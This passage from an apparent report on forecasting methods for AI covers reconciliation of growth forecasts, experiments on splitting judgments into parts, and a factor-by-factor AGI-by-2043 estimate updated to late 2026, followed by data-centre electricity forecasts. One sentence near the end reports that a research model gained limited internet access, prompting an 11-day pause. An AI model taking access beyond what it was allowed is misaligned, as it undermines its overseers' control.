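In the example, *v* is 0.01 and *u* is 0.025. With *c* = 0, the weight is 0.29, as before. With *c* = 0.01, equal to the direct variance, the weight is zero and the reconciled total stays at 0.65. The summed forecast then has the same error as the direct forecast plus some unrelated noise, so it is less accurate and adds no information. This value of *c* corresponds to a correlation of 0.63, which is quite plausible for two forecasts by the same team.

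The direct forecast can still improve the forecasts of the parts. If all the shared error is in spending, reconciliation leaves compute at 0.65 but raises spending to 0.483 and price-performance to 0.167.

Above a covariance of 0.01, the weight becomes negative. At 0.0125 it is −0.25, and the reconciled total is 0.675, higher than either original forecast. The formula still holds if the covariance is accurate, but a small error in estimating the covariance could produce the same result. If the two forecasts come from least-squares lines fitted to the same dates, the identity for fitted lines guarantees that they agree exactly, so there is no gap to reconcile, and W has no inverse.

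### How well it works on real data

The review *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) concludes that reconciliation can make forecasts more accurate as well as coherent. It covers economics, energy, tourism, retail and demography. But according to *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, the largest improvements come in series whose base forecasts were poor, while some other series get worse. It proposes selecting which series take part in reconciliation, so that a badly forecast series cannot make the other forecasts worse.

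Researchers often test these methods on Australian tourism data, which statisticians break down by purpose of travel, by state, and by whether visitors stay in the regional capital or elsewhere. Nixtla's documentation compares reconciliation methods on these data at each level. Tourism is a fairly favourable case, because many related series follow the same yearly pattern.

Steinmeister and Pauly tested reconciliation on semiconductor sales, which are closer to AI. They used monthly world sales from 1991 to 2023, arranged in a hierarchy of 110 product categories. They forecast each of the 68 months from January 2018 to August 2023 one month ahead, reconciled the forecasts and measured the change in root mean square error. Their forecasting models included ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors, and ETS, which tracks a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern.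 Negative figures mean the reconciled forecasts had smaller errors than the base forecasts.

| Level | ARIMA, bottom-up | ARIMA, minimum trace | ETS, bottom-up | ETS, minimum trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total | +19.3% | +3.1% | −2.4% | −6.5% |
| First split | +19.9% | +3.8% | −0.7% | −5.2% |
| Second split | +0.8% | −8.9% | +2.9% | −2.3% |
| Finest split | 0% | −9.7% | 0% | −4.2% |
| Average over all levels | +11.2% | −1.9% | −0.4% | −4.9% |

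With ARIMA, minimum-trace reconciliation improved the detailed forecasts by nearly a tenth but made the forecast of total sales worse. The summed forecast was far less accurate than the direct one, so it should have received very little weight in the total. Either the estimate of W was wrong or some of the forecasts were biased. Someone who only cares about the total, as many AI forecasters do, would have done better to use the direct ARIMA forecast without reconciling it.

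The choice of forecasting model mattered more than reconciliation. Reconciliation improved the ETS forecasts at every level, but their average error afterward was about $325 million, compared with $309 million for the unreconciled ARIMA forecasts.

### Short series and an uncertain W

In practice, forecasters don't know W and have to estimate it from past errors. A hierarchy of *n* series has *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 separate variances and covariances, or 6,105 for 110 series. Some of the semiconductor categories had only 24 months of history when testing began. With too few observations, the estimated matrix may have no inverse.

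The usual fix is shrinkage, which multiplies every estimated covariance by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the variances unchanged. If the covariance of 0.01 in the compute example came from only a few past errors, a forecaster might halve it to 0.005, which would give the summed forecast a weight of 0.2 and make the reconciled total 0.63. As an alternative, Steinmeister and Pauly proposed an iterative method that reconciles one small branch of the hierarchy at a time and repeats until the forecasts stop changing, so it doesn't require the full W.

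They tested these methods in simulations with series of 15, 30 and 60 observations, holding back the last few to score the forecasts. In a hierarchy of 15 series with correlated errors, minimum-trace reconciliation with shrinkage reduced the average error by 5.2% for ETS forecasts and 9.1% for ARIMA forecasts. Adding up the parts did about as well with ETS, reducing the error by 5.3%. With only 15 observations, structural scaling, which estimates no covariances, reduced the ETS error by 5.0% averaged over the four periods ahead, compared with 2.9% for minimum trace.

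In a hierarchy of more than 500 series, minimum-trace reconciliation raised the average error by 0.7% with ETS and 2.2% with ARIMA. At the finest level, it raised the error by 7.5% and 10.5%, respectively. Structural scaling reduced the average error by 2.9% with ETS and 3.3% with ARIMA, and the better of two iterative versions reduced it by 3.6% and 4.2%. Minimum trace performed best with a third model, Gaussian process regression, but that model's forecasts were the least accurate before reconciliation.

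In this simulation, accuracy suffered mostly at longer horizons. With ETS forecasts and 90 observations, minimum trace reduced the average error by 0.8% one step ahead but raised it by 4.7% over eight steps. One possible reason is that forecasters usually estimate W from one-step errors. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, note that there is no standard way to estimate it for longer horizons. A common shortcut is to multiply the one-step W by a constant. The constant cancels out of G, so the weights are the same for next year as for five years ahead. Those weights would be wrong for AI if, say, errors in spending forecasts grow much faster with the horizon than errors in chip forecasts.

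Carrara and colleagues focus on forecast ranges, which are systematically too narrow when an estimated W is treated as the true one. Their method starts with a prior distribution for W, based on the errors of very simple forecasts such as "no change", and updates it with the errors of the actual forecasting models. The resulting forecasts follow a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. On three tourism datasets, the method gave consistently better ranges than the standard method and similar point forecasts.

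Their formulas also make the range depend on how much the forecasts disagree. In standard minimum-trace reconciliation, the reconciled standard error for compute is 0.085 whether the forecasts differ by 0.01 or by 1. With a t-distribution, the range widens as the difference grows. If the prior and the observed errors together supply 12 degrees of freedom (roughly, 12 observations' worth of information about W), increasing the difference from 0.10 to 0.40 widens the range by about 23%.

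Other recent work changes how forecasters choose the weights. Aikawa and colleagues put a lower and an upper bound on every entry of the covariance matrix, then choose the G that performs best in the worst case within those bounds. They report more accurate forecasts than existing methods on five real datasets. Li and colleagues add a penalty that can pull the weights towards equality, since a simple average often does as well as estimated weights when data are scarce. In the compute example, the simple average of 0.65 and 0.55 is 0.60. If the stated errors are right and independent, its standard error is 0.094, slightly worse than the optimum of 0.085.

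Someone forecasting AI with three series has only six error variances and covariances to estimate, but perhaps seven yearly errors to estimate them from. If those errors are normally distributed, the true standard error of the spending forecast could easily be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.2 times the estimate. For an estimate of 0.15, that puts the reconciled total between 0.604 and 0.642, or growth of 4.0 to 4.4 times a year. The range is small because, when the errors are independent, the reconciled total always lies between the two original forecasts. The covariance between the direct and summed forecasts matters more, because raising it from 0 to 0.0125 moves the total from 0.621 to 0.675. The forecaster has to judge this covariance, as with the correlations among the parts, and can do so by considering how much the two forecasts depend on the same data and assumptions.

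### Applying it to AI forecasts

The matrix S can only add and subtract series, possibly with fixed weights, so a product such as compute must first be converted to logs, as in the example. Athanasopoulos and colleagues allow any linear constraint, so the method covers sums of logs. But a forecast that is unbiased in logs is biased in FLOP. If the reconciled growth rate has a standard error of 0.085 and any error persists for five years, the median forecast is growth by a factor of about 1,280. The mean is about 60% higher, because an upward error adds more FLOP than a downward error of the same size in logs removes.

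Working in logs is difficult when the total is a sum. Compute across several companies adds up in FLOP/s, while each company's compute is a product of spending and price-performance, which is additive only in logs, so no single summing matrix S describes both steps. A forecaster can approximate the log growth of a sum by averaging the parts' log growth, weighted by their shares, but the shares change when the parts grow at different rates. In the earlier example of a slow part of 80 and a fast part of 20, holding the shares fixed gives first-year growth of 72%, when the true figure is 80%. After four years, it gives a total of about 880 instead of 2,025.

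The identity must also be complete. If the spending series measured the value of the computing cluster instead of the cost of a run, compute growth would have a third term for growth in the length of training runs. Runs that lengthen by 13% a year add 0.053 to annual log growth, about half the gap in the example. Without this term, reconciliation would treat the contribution of longer runs as forecasting error and attribute most of it to spending.

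Compute equals spending times price-performance at every date, even if heavy investment speeds up chip development. That feedback does change W, because a forecaster who underestimates spending will then tend to underestimate price-performance too. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two errors, reconciliation raises the price-performance forecast from 0.150 to 0.165, twice the adjustment it makes when the errors are independent. But W describes only how errors have moved together so far. Forecasting what would happen to price-performance if investment suddenly stopped requires a model of the feedback itself.

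Bottlenecks differ from sums because they set a maximum. If electricity caps the size of the largest possible training run, a compute forecast below that cap is consistent with it. Minimum-trace reconciliation would still move the two numbers together. A better approach, called conditioning, is to start from a joint probability distribution for the two quantities and keep only the combinations in which compute does not exceed the cap. Carrara and colleagues use conditioning for ordinary sums.

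Suppose a trend forecast puts the largest run at 10³⁰ FLOP, with a standard error of 0.3 in log10, and a separate estimate puts the electricity cap at 10²⁹·⁶, with a standard error of 0.4. If the errors are independent and normal, ruling out runs above the cap lowers the mean of the trend forecast to about 10²⁹·⁷⁵ and raises the mean of the cap estimate to about 10³⁰. If the trend forecast were 10²⁹ and the cap 10³⁰, both would move by less than 0.02 in log10. Epoch AI made a similar correction by judgment when it cut its spending projection.

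## Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

Many questions about advanced AI have no data series to extend, so forecasters have to guess. Psychologists have tested whether people guess better when they break a question into parts. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities, such as the number of car accidents in the US each year. They randomly assigned people either to estimate a quantity directly (a "global" estimate) or to estimate factors that can be multiplied together to get it.

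They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. An estimate of half or twice the true value therefore scores 2. The table shows the geometric mean of the error ratios (the average taken in logs). The last column is the error of the global estimates divided by the error of the estimates made in parts, so a figure below 1 means that splitting made the estimates worse.

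| Quantity | True value | Global error | Error in parts | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
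| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help with extreme quantities, which they defined here as numbers of seven or more digits, when people were very unsure of them. Splitting helped with five of the six, though only three of those improvements were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong reported an improvement of about 20-fold, but this is the median difference between the two error ratios, 19.8. Subtracting ratios exaggerates the gain, because a fall from 40 to 20 counts as 20 points although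 the error has only halved. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about fourfold for the extreme quantities and a median loss of about 1.5-fold for the other four.

The car-accident result is also less certain than it looks. According to MacGregor and Armstrong's quartiles, a quarter of the split estimates were below about 1.2 million, a twentieth of the true number, and another quarter were above 63 million. With misses that large, the geometric mean error could not have been below about 2.7, so either the figure of 1.9 or the quartiles must be wrong. Splitting helped a great deal in both cases, and the median gain is the same.

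### When splitting a guess works

MacGregor and Armstrong gave three conditions for success:

- The target is hard to estimate directly.
- People can estimate the parts with smaller relative errors than the target.
- The errors in the parts don't have a strong positive correlation. Ideally they go in opposite directions.

If someone overestimates two factors by 20% each, the product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If they overestimate one by 20% and underestimate the other by 20%, the product is only 4% too low. The covariance term of the variance formula captures this effect across many guesses.

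The estimates of Argentine immigration did not meet two of these conditions. People disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, and their errors were not independent. MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed people would know one of the parts, the US population, but the median guess was off by a factor of almost two. In a practical forecast, people could look that number up.

The number of digits is a crude test of whether a quantity is extreme, since changing miles to inches adds digits without making a distance harder to judge. MacGregor and Armstrong also lowered their threshold from more than seven digits to seven or more after analysing earlier data. For an important question, they suggest asking about 20 people for direct estimates, checking whether the answers are both large and widely spread, and then comparing that spread with the spread of the estimates for the parts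 and of the recombined answer.

Splitting a question into parts did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who guessed in parts expected 33%, but only 9% did. So splitting mainly prevented enormous errors and did not increase the share of answers that were nearly exact.

### Earlier studies and the 35% figure

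MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier experiments, one by Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) and one by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988). Splitting the judgment into parts reduced the error on all nine extreme and uncertain quantities. The typical error ratio fell from 18.0 to 5.7 for the three such quantities in the 1975 data, and from 99.3 to 3.0 for the six in the 1988 data. For five ordinary quantities in the 1988 study, splitting raised the typical error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

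The 33-fold gain in the 1988 data is so much larger partly because it was calculated differently. It is based on the error of each group's average estimate, whereas the 1975 result is based on individuals' errors. Averaging cancels random errors but leaves shared ones, such as the tendency to guess too low when a number is huge. Averaging therefore favours splitting if estimates of the parts have mostly random errors and direct guesses have mostly shared ones.

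In *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014) made the more general claim that decomposition reduces forecast error by 35% on average. Their draft bases this figure on the 13 of 21 comparisons that measured the size of the effect. In *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, Tessier and Armstrong (2015) attribute the same figure to eight of 16 studies.

The average combines results for sums and products, and for statistical forecasts and judgments. In one study, seven teams of experts who estimated how long projects would take had 49% smaller errors when they added up estimates of the parts. In another, statistical forecasts of pairs of series had 26% smaller errors when researchers forecast each series separately. The evidence closest to a forecaster's guess comes from three experiments by MacGregor (2001), in which multiplying estimates of the parts reduced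 the median error ratio by 36%, 50% and 67%. All 31 questions involved high uncertainty, where splitting a judgment should help most.

Armstrong and colleagues also wrote that they found no study in which following any of their guidelines harmed accuracy. Yet in the 1994 experiment, which Armstrong co-wrote, splitting made the error on Argentine immigration almost ten times as large. A forecaster who relied on the 35% average would not see when splitting helps and when it hurts.

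Tessier and Armstrong's own test illustrates another problem with the average. They forecast US hotel and motel sales by estimating the current level and adding a forecast of change, which reduced errors by 29% with one model of change and 45% with another. But the forecasts they compared against were made the same way, except with a different starting level. Those forecasts started from the government's preliminary survey, which was off by 10.5% on average, while theirs started from an average of the survey and a second estimate, which was off by 4.4%. The test therefore mostly measured the benefit of knowing current sales more accurately.

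### Adding up judgments

Addition raises different problems from multiplication. In *The Sum and Its Parts*, Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas asked students to forecast demand for two products. The students saw 80 periods of past demand, then forecast 30 more, one at a time. Some forecast the total directly. Others forecast each product, and the researchers added the forecasts together. In one version a single person forecast both products, and in another the researchers paired forecasts from two people.

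Demand had both lasting shifts and temporary noise. Kremer and colleagues varied whether each moved demand for the two products together or in opposite directions. The table gives the average absolute error in the forecast of the total.

| Lasting shifts | Noise | Best possible forecast | Direct judgment | Sum, one person | Sum, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 70.9 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
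| Together | Together | 97.9 | 124.4 | 120.4 | 111.7 |
| Opposite | Opposite | 17.6 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 59.1 |
| Together | Opposite | 60.2 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Opposite | Together | 70.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

People's forecasts contain random errors, which are larger when the series is more erratic. If the two products rise and fall together, their total is very erratic, so direct forecasts of it are poor. Adding up two people's forecasts works better because their random errors partly cancel. If the products move in opposite directions, the total hardly changes and is easy to forecast directly, but someone forecasting the products separately sees two erratic series and makes large errors in both.

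The last two rows show a different mistake, which Kremer and colleagues call tunnel vision. If lasting shifts in demand move both products' sales in the same direction and noise moves them in opposite directions, then when both products sell more than expected, the change is probably lasting, and the next forecast of the total should move by 98% of the surprise. If instead lasting shifts move sales in opposite directions and noise moves them in the same direction, the forecast should move by only 15%. People forecasting the total moved their forecasts by 82% and 42%, so they noticed some of the difference. People forecasting the individual products moved theirs by about 70% in both cases, because they ignored what one product's surprise implied about the other.

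Professional forecasters were also more accurate when they forecast directly. Twenty-three of them, from a large US company, took part in the two tunnel-vision conditions, and their direct forecasts had errors 11–12% smaller than their summed ones. However, they were given only past sales. A company's regional managers might know about a new competitor or a lost customer, and that knowledge could make their separate forecasts worth adding up.

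### Chains of probabilities

Forecasters also split events, such as the arrival of a technology, into steps that all have to happen. The conjunction rule says that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. For three steps A, B and C, the exact formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. This matters when the steps share a cause. For example, a technology might need ten steps, and research might be equally likely to be easy, giving each step an 80% chance, or hard, giving each a 20% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.1%. The true probability is half of 0.8¹⁰, or about 5.4%, which is about 55 times as high.

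The formula gives the right answer when the conditional probabilities are correct. The first step has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, that is evidence that research is easy, which raises the chance of the second step to 68%. If the second also succeeds, the chance of the third rises to 76%, and by the later steps the chance is close to 80%. A forecaster therefore has to imagine that the earlier steps have succeeded and ask what else would be different.

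The political forecaster Nate Silver made this mistake in 2015. He gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president, which Trump went on to win. A candidate who had survived five stages would probably have had a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

### Ten factors for AGI by 2043

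Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. They wrote for a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, including any robots the work needs, and they also required the AI to be in use on a large scale. They called this "transformative" AGI.

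The first column of the table below gives their estimates. The other columns show the effect of raising every estimate by 10 percentage points (capped at 100%), doubling the odds of success, or halving the chance of failure.

| Step by 2043, given the steps above it | Estimate | +10 points | Odds doubled | Failure halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
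| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 50% | 57% | 70% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 26% | 28% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available at scale | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 56% | 63% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 82% | 85% |
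| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.3%** | **3.3%** | **12%** |

Halving every chance of failure multiplies the result by 30 and brings it into the judges' range. No single change in that column is unreasonable, except perhaps the jump from 16% to 58% for running costs, but all the changes have to go in the same direction. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try their own figures and stress how hard it is to reach even 10%. For example, setting the probabilities for robots and chip production to 100% and for running costs to 80% gives only 7%.

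Running costs account for a third of the total on a log scale, more than any other factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 2023 prices, that much computation would cost about $1 million an hour, so costs would have to fall by nearly five orders of magnitude to reach $25 an hour. They divided the computation an AGI might need into ten equally likely ranges, from less than a ten-thousandth of the brain's to more than ten thousand times as much. They then gave chips a 50% chance of becoming about 10 times as cost-effective and a 40% chance of becoming about 100 times as cost-effective, with small chances of larger gains. The combinations that cost less than $25 an hour have a total probability of 16%.

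They expected learning to be a bottleneck because people acquire most skills by acting, seeing the result and trying again. A person needs 20 or 30 years of such practice to become a chemist or a lawyer, and faster computers don't make a soufflé bake faster. An AI that learned the same way could not be ready by 2043, even if someone invented the algorithms in the 2030s. To meet that date, developers would need accurate simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel.

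To estimate the risk from war, they started with forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and of a war between great powers. They put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042 at 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of a delay caused by war.

### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps. Three mistakes make the estimate too low: leaving out other routes to the same outcome, failing to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened, and being reluctant to call any step nearly certain.

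A chain of steps gives the probability of only one route to the outcome, so leaving out other routes can make the estimate too low. If a separate route has an independent 5% chance, adding it to a chain of 0.4% gives about 5.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are generic and don't depend on any particular design, except for the assumption that AGI will run on transistors. The robot factor is easier to dispute. AI that did nearly all office work and research could transform the economy without robots, although it might not meet the contest's definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tell readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that factor to 100%, which raises the total to 0.7%. Removing the learning factor as well raises it to 1.7%.

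They point out that they did adjust their conditional probabilities. They assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world, but would also face a greater risk of war and regulation because rivals and workers would feel threatened. These adjustments partly offset each other.

The order of the steps causes a subtler problem. The war factor comes after the chip factor, so strictly it should be the chance of avoiding a disruptive war given that the world has already built enough chips. Such a world has probably avoided an invasion of Taiwan, so the factor should be well above 70%. Alternatively, the 46% for chips could be read as assuming peace, but then the war factor belongs before it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge in a footnote that a different order might make more sense in places, but they don't work one out.

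The risk of derailment also depends on how fast software progresses. They assumed that if AGI arrived by 2043, it would arrive near the end of the period, leaving almost 20 years for something to go wrong. If software progress were fast enough to produce AGI by 2033, there would be half as many years in which a war or depression could interrupt it. They accept that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should substantially lower their estimate of the risk of derailment.

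Reluctance to give high probabilities can do just as much damage, because caution that is reasonable for one step compounds over many into high confidence that the event won't happen. Ten steps at 95% each multiply to about 60%, but if the forecaster lowers each one to 85% out of caution, the result is about 20%. The paper shows some signs of this reluctance. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found it hard to forecast "anything resembling 80% or higher" for algorithms, and hard to have more than 80% confidence that war would not interfere.

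They defend the method by applying it to 2100. With more time, learning speed stops mattering, most other factors rise to 90% or more, and the combined probability is 41%. This shows that the method can produce a large number, but not that the factors for 2043 are right.

The main argument for splitting a judgment into parts is that people who judge an event as a whole neglect how many things it requires. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. Most chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They seem to have anchored on the 90% and not reduced it enough. Someone who estimates a 30% chance of AGI without splitting the judgment could be making the same mistake.

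Professional forecasters can break the conjunction rule, the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked analysts at a forecasting conference about the coming year. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of.

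### Unpacking an event

In a related experiment from *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Naming the parts of an event, which is called unpacking, usually makes the event seem more likely.

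People also give too little weight to whatever a list omits. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Removing several branches should have raised that share to 47%, but it rose to only 14%.

These results imply that a forecaster who lists ten requirements for AGI will tend to overrate the chance that it fails to arrive, because the list unpacks the ways it could fail. Listing several routes to AGI would tend to have the opposite effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders demonstrate this unintentionally in an appendix. They describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and observe that a neutral starting guess might then be 2 in 22, or 9%. They concede that listing two failures and 20 successes would have suggested 91%.

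As a practical check, a forecaster can estimate the chance of success from its steps, separately estimate the chance of failure from its causes, and see whether the two add up to 100%. If they add up to 130%, listing the parts has inflated at least one of the estimates.

### What events to late 2026 have tested

Three and a half years into the 20-year forecast, the evidence bears most on its software factors. In estimating these, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were impressed by how slowly AI had learned to drive and to read medical scans. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is far short of doing nearly all valuable work, but it makes the forecast's 60% estimate for algorithms look low.

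The learning factor has changed more. Developers train a leading model in months, and it can then do skilled programming that people take years to learn. Training for computer work has largely succeeded without decades of trial and error. Physical skills remain harder to train because a simulation has to match the real world.

Running costs have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $100 an hour averaged over 24 hours. That amount doesn't buy a full replacement for a researcher, and it may buy the work of more than one, so it can't be compared directly with the $25 target, but it is much closer to $25 than to $1 million. Chips are also improving faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. If they keep improving by 1.49 times a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the rate since 2023, a dollar would buy 100 times as much computation by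 about 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given a 48% chance of that much progress within 20 years. Even so, if a thousandfold improvement were certain, the factor in their calculation would rise only from 16% to about 30%, because the amount of computation an AGI needs is so uncertain.

In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's low estimate, AIs doing a tenth of human work would need about 2 billion H100s. The five leading developers had a combined 6.1 million in December 2025. If that number doubled every seven months, as the world's capacity has been doing, it would reach 2 billion in about five years. But that many chips would draw about 3,000 gigawatts with 2023 hardware, around six times what the US generates, so the growth depends heavily on more efficient chips as well as new power plants. Robot production is further behind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a need for about 40 million robots a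 year, and nobody builds them on anything like that scale.

Events have tested the factors for deliberate delay only mildly. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest models but does not forbid training them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A pause that short would hardly affect a forecast for 2043.

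No war, pandemic or depression has stopped the growth of AI computing, but this is weak evidence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance of avoiding all three until 2043. If the risk is constant, the chance of getting through the first three and a half years was 91%, and having done so raises the chance for the whole period only to 66%. They also expected the danger of war to grow as AGI came closer.

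Suppose a forecaster now gives 80% each to algorithms and fast learning, 50% to running costs, 70% to chips and power, and 66% to avoiding all three disasters, and leaves the other factors unchanged. The product is 5.6%, or 14 times the original estimate, although none of the ten factors is settled. Much of the increase comes from better models, which improved the software, lowered the cost of a given task and attracted the money that paid for more chips.

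## Forecasts of data-centre electricity use

Some past forecasts of data-centre electricity use have proved too high and others too low. In the mid-2010s, forecasters who scaled up past use predicted steep growth, but use stayed almost flat. Others, who worked from equipment counts, expected use to stay flat and missed the growth caused by AI servers. Most figures for past use are also estimates, because few countries meter data centres separately, but the forecast errors are too large for that uncertainty to explain.

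### Two ways to make the forecast

Extrapolation scales up an estimate of past use. The simplest version applies a growth rate directly to electricity use. Mytton and Ashtine, in *Sources of data center energy estimates*, describe a 2013 forecast by Corcoran and Andrae that assumed growth of 12% a year for 2011 and 2012, then 7.5%, 14% or 20% a year until 2017. Applied to a later estimate of 2010 use, 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), those rates give about 350, 470 or 610 TWh in 2017.

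Other extrapolations tie electricity to data traffic. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, used this formula:

electricity this year = electricity last year × (traffic this year ÷ traffic last year) × (1 − efficiency gain).

In their middle scenario, they multiplied 2010 traffic of 1,400 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) by 0.14 TWh per exabyte to get 196 TWh. They then applied the formula year by year to 2030:

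| Scenario | Traffic in 2030, exabytes | Efficiency gain per year to 2021 | Gain per year from 2022 | Electricity in 2030, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80,000 | 15% | 5% | about 1,140 |
| Expected | 107,000 | 10% | 5% | 2,967 |
| Worst | 156,000 | 5% | 5% | 8,253 |

Data centres were expected to use 7.5% of the world's projected electricity, according to IIR's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Andrae and Edler called their method top-down, although it multiplies two parts, traffic and electricity per unit of traffic. They chose it because they did not know in detail how each device and its use would change. The method therefore used one assumed rate for all improvements in efficiency.

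The alternative is a bottom-up forecast, in which the forecaster estimates how many servers, storage drives and network devices are running, multiplies each number by the device's average power draw and by the 8,760 hours in a year, and adds the results. The forecaster then multiplies the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, to account for cooling and losses in the power supply.

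*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the US for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It estimates the number of running servers from yearly shipments and an assumed lifetime. In its main forecast for 2030, nearly 19 million AI servers draw an average of about 2.1 kilowatts each, or roughly 350 TWh a year. Cooling and other overhead, at a PUE of about 1.14, raise this to 400 TWh. Ordinary servers, storage, networks and their cooling account for the rest of the forecast.

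### Why the extrapolations were too high

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, gives an equipment-based estimate of data-centre energy use worldwide. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The team measured computing output in compute instances, which are virtual machines running on physical servers.

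| World's data centres | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | 194 to 205 TWh, up 6% |
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Data traffic | 11 times as much |
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Physical servers | up 30% |
| Servers per workload | down to a fifth |
| Electricity per terabyte stored | down to almost a tenth |
| PUE | down 25% |

Electricity per unit of traffic therefore fell by about 25% a year, compared with the 5–15% that Andrae and Edler assumed. Putting the 11-fold rise in traffic into their formula gives about 930 TWh for 2018 in the expected scenario and 570 TWh in the best one. Both estimates would be too high even if Masanet and colleagues had missed half of the electricity that data centres used.

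*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) gives three reasons for the improvement in energy efficiency. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. Virtualisation software let one server run many applications that had needed separate machines. Companies moved most of their computing to very large facilities with efficient cooling.

A count of equipment reveals these changes, while traffic data alone do not. Output rose 6.5-fold, but the number of servers rose by only 30% because each one handled five times as many workloads. A 25% fall in PUE offset that increase, since 1.3 × 0.75 is about 0.98. If the average server kept drawing the same power, electricity use for servers and their cooling would hardly have changed.

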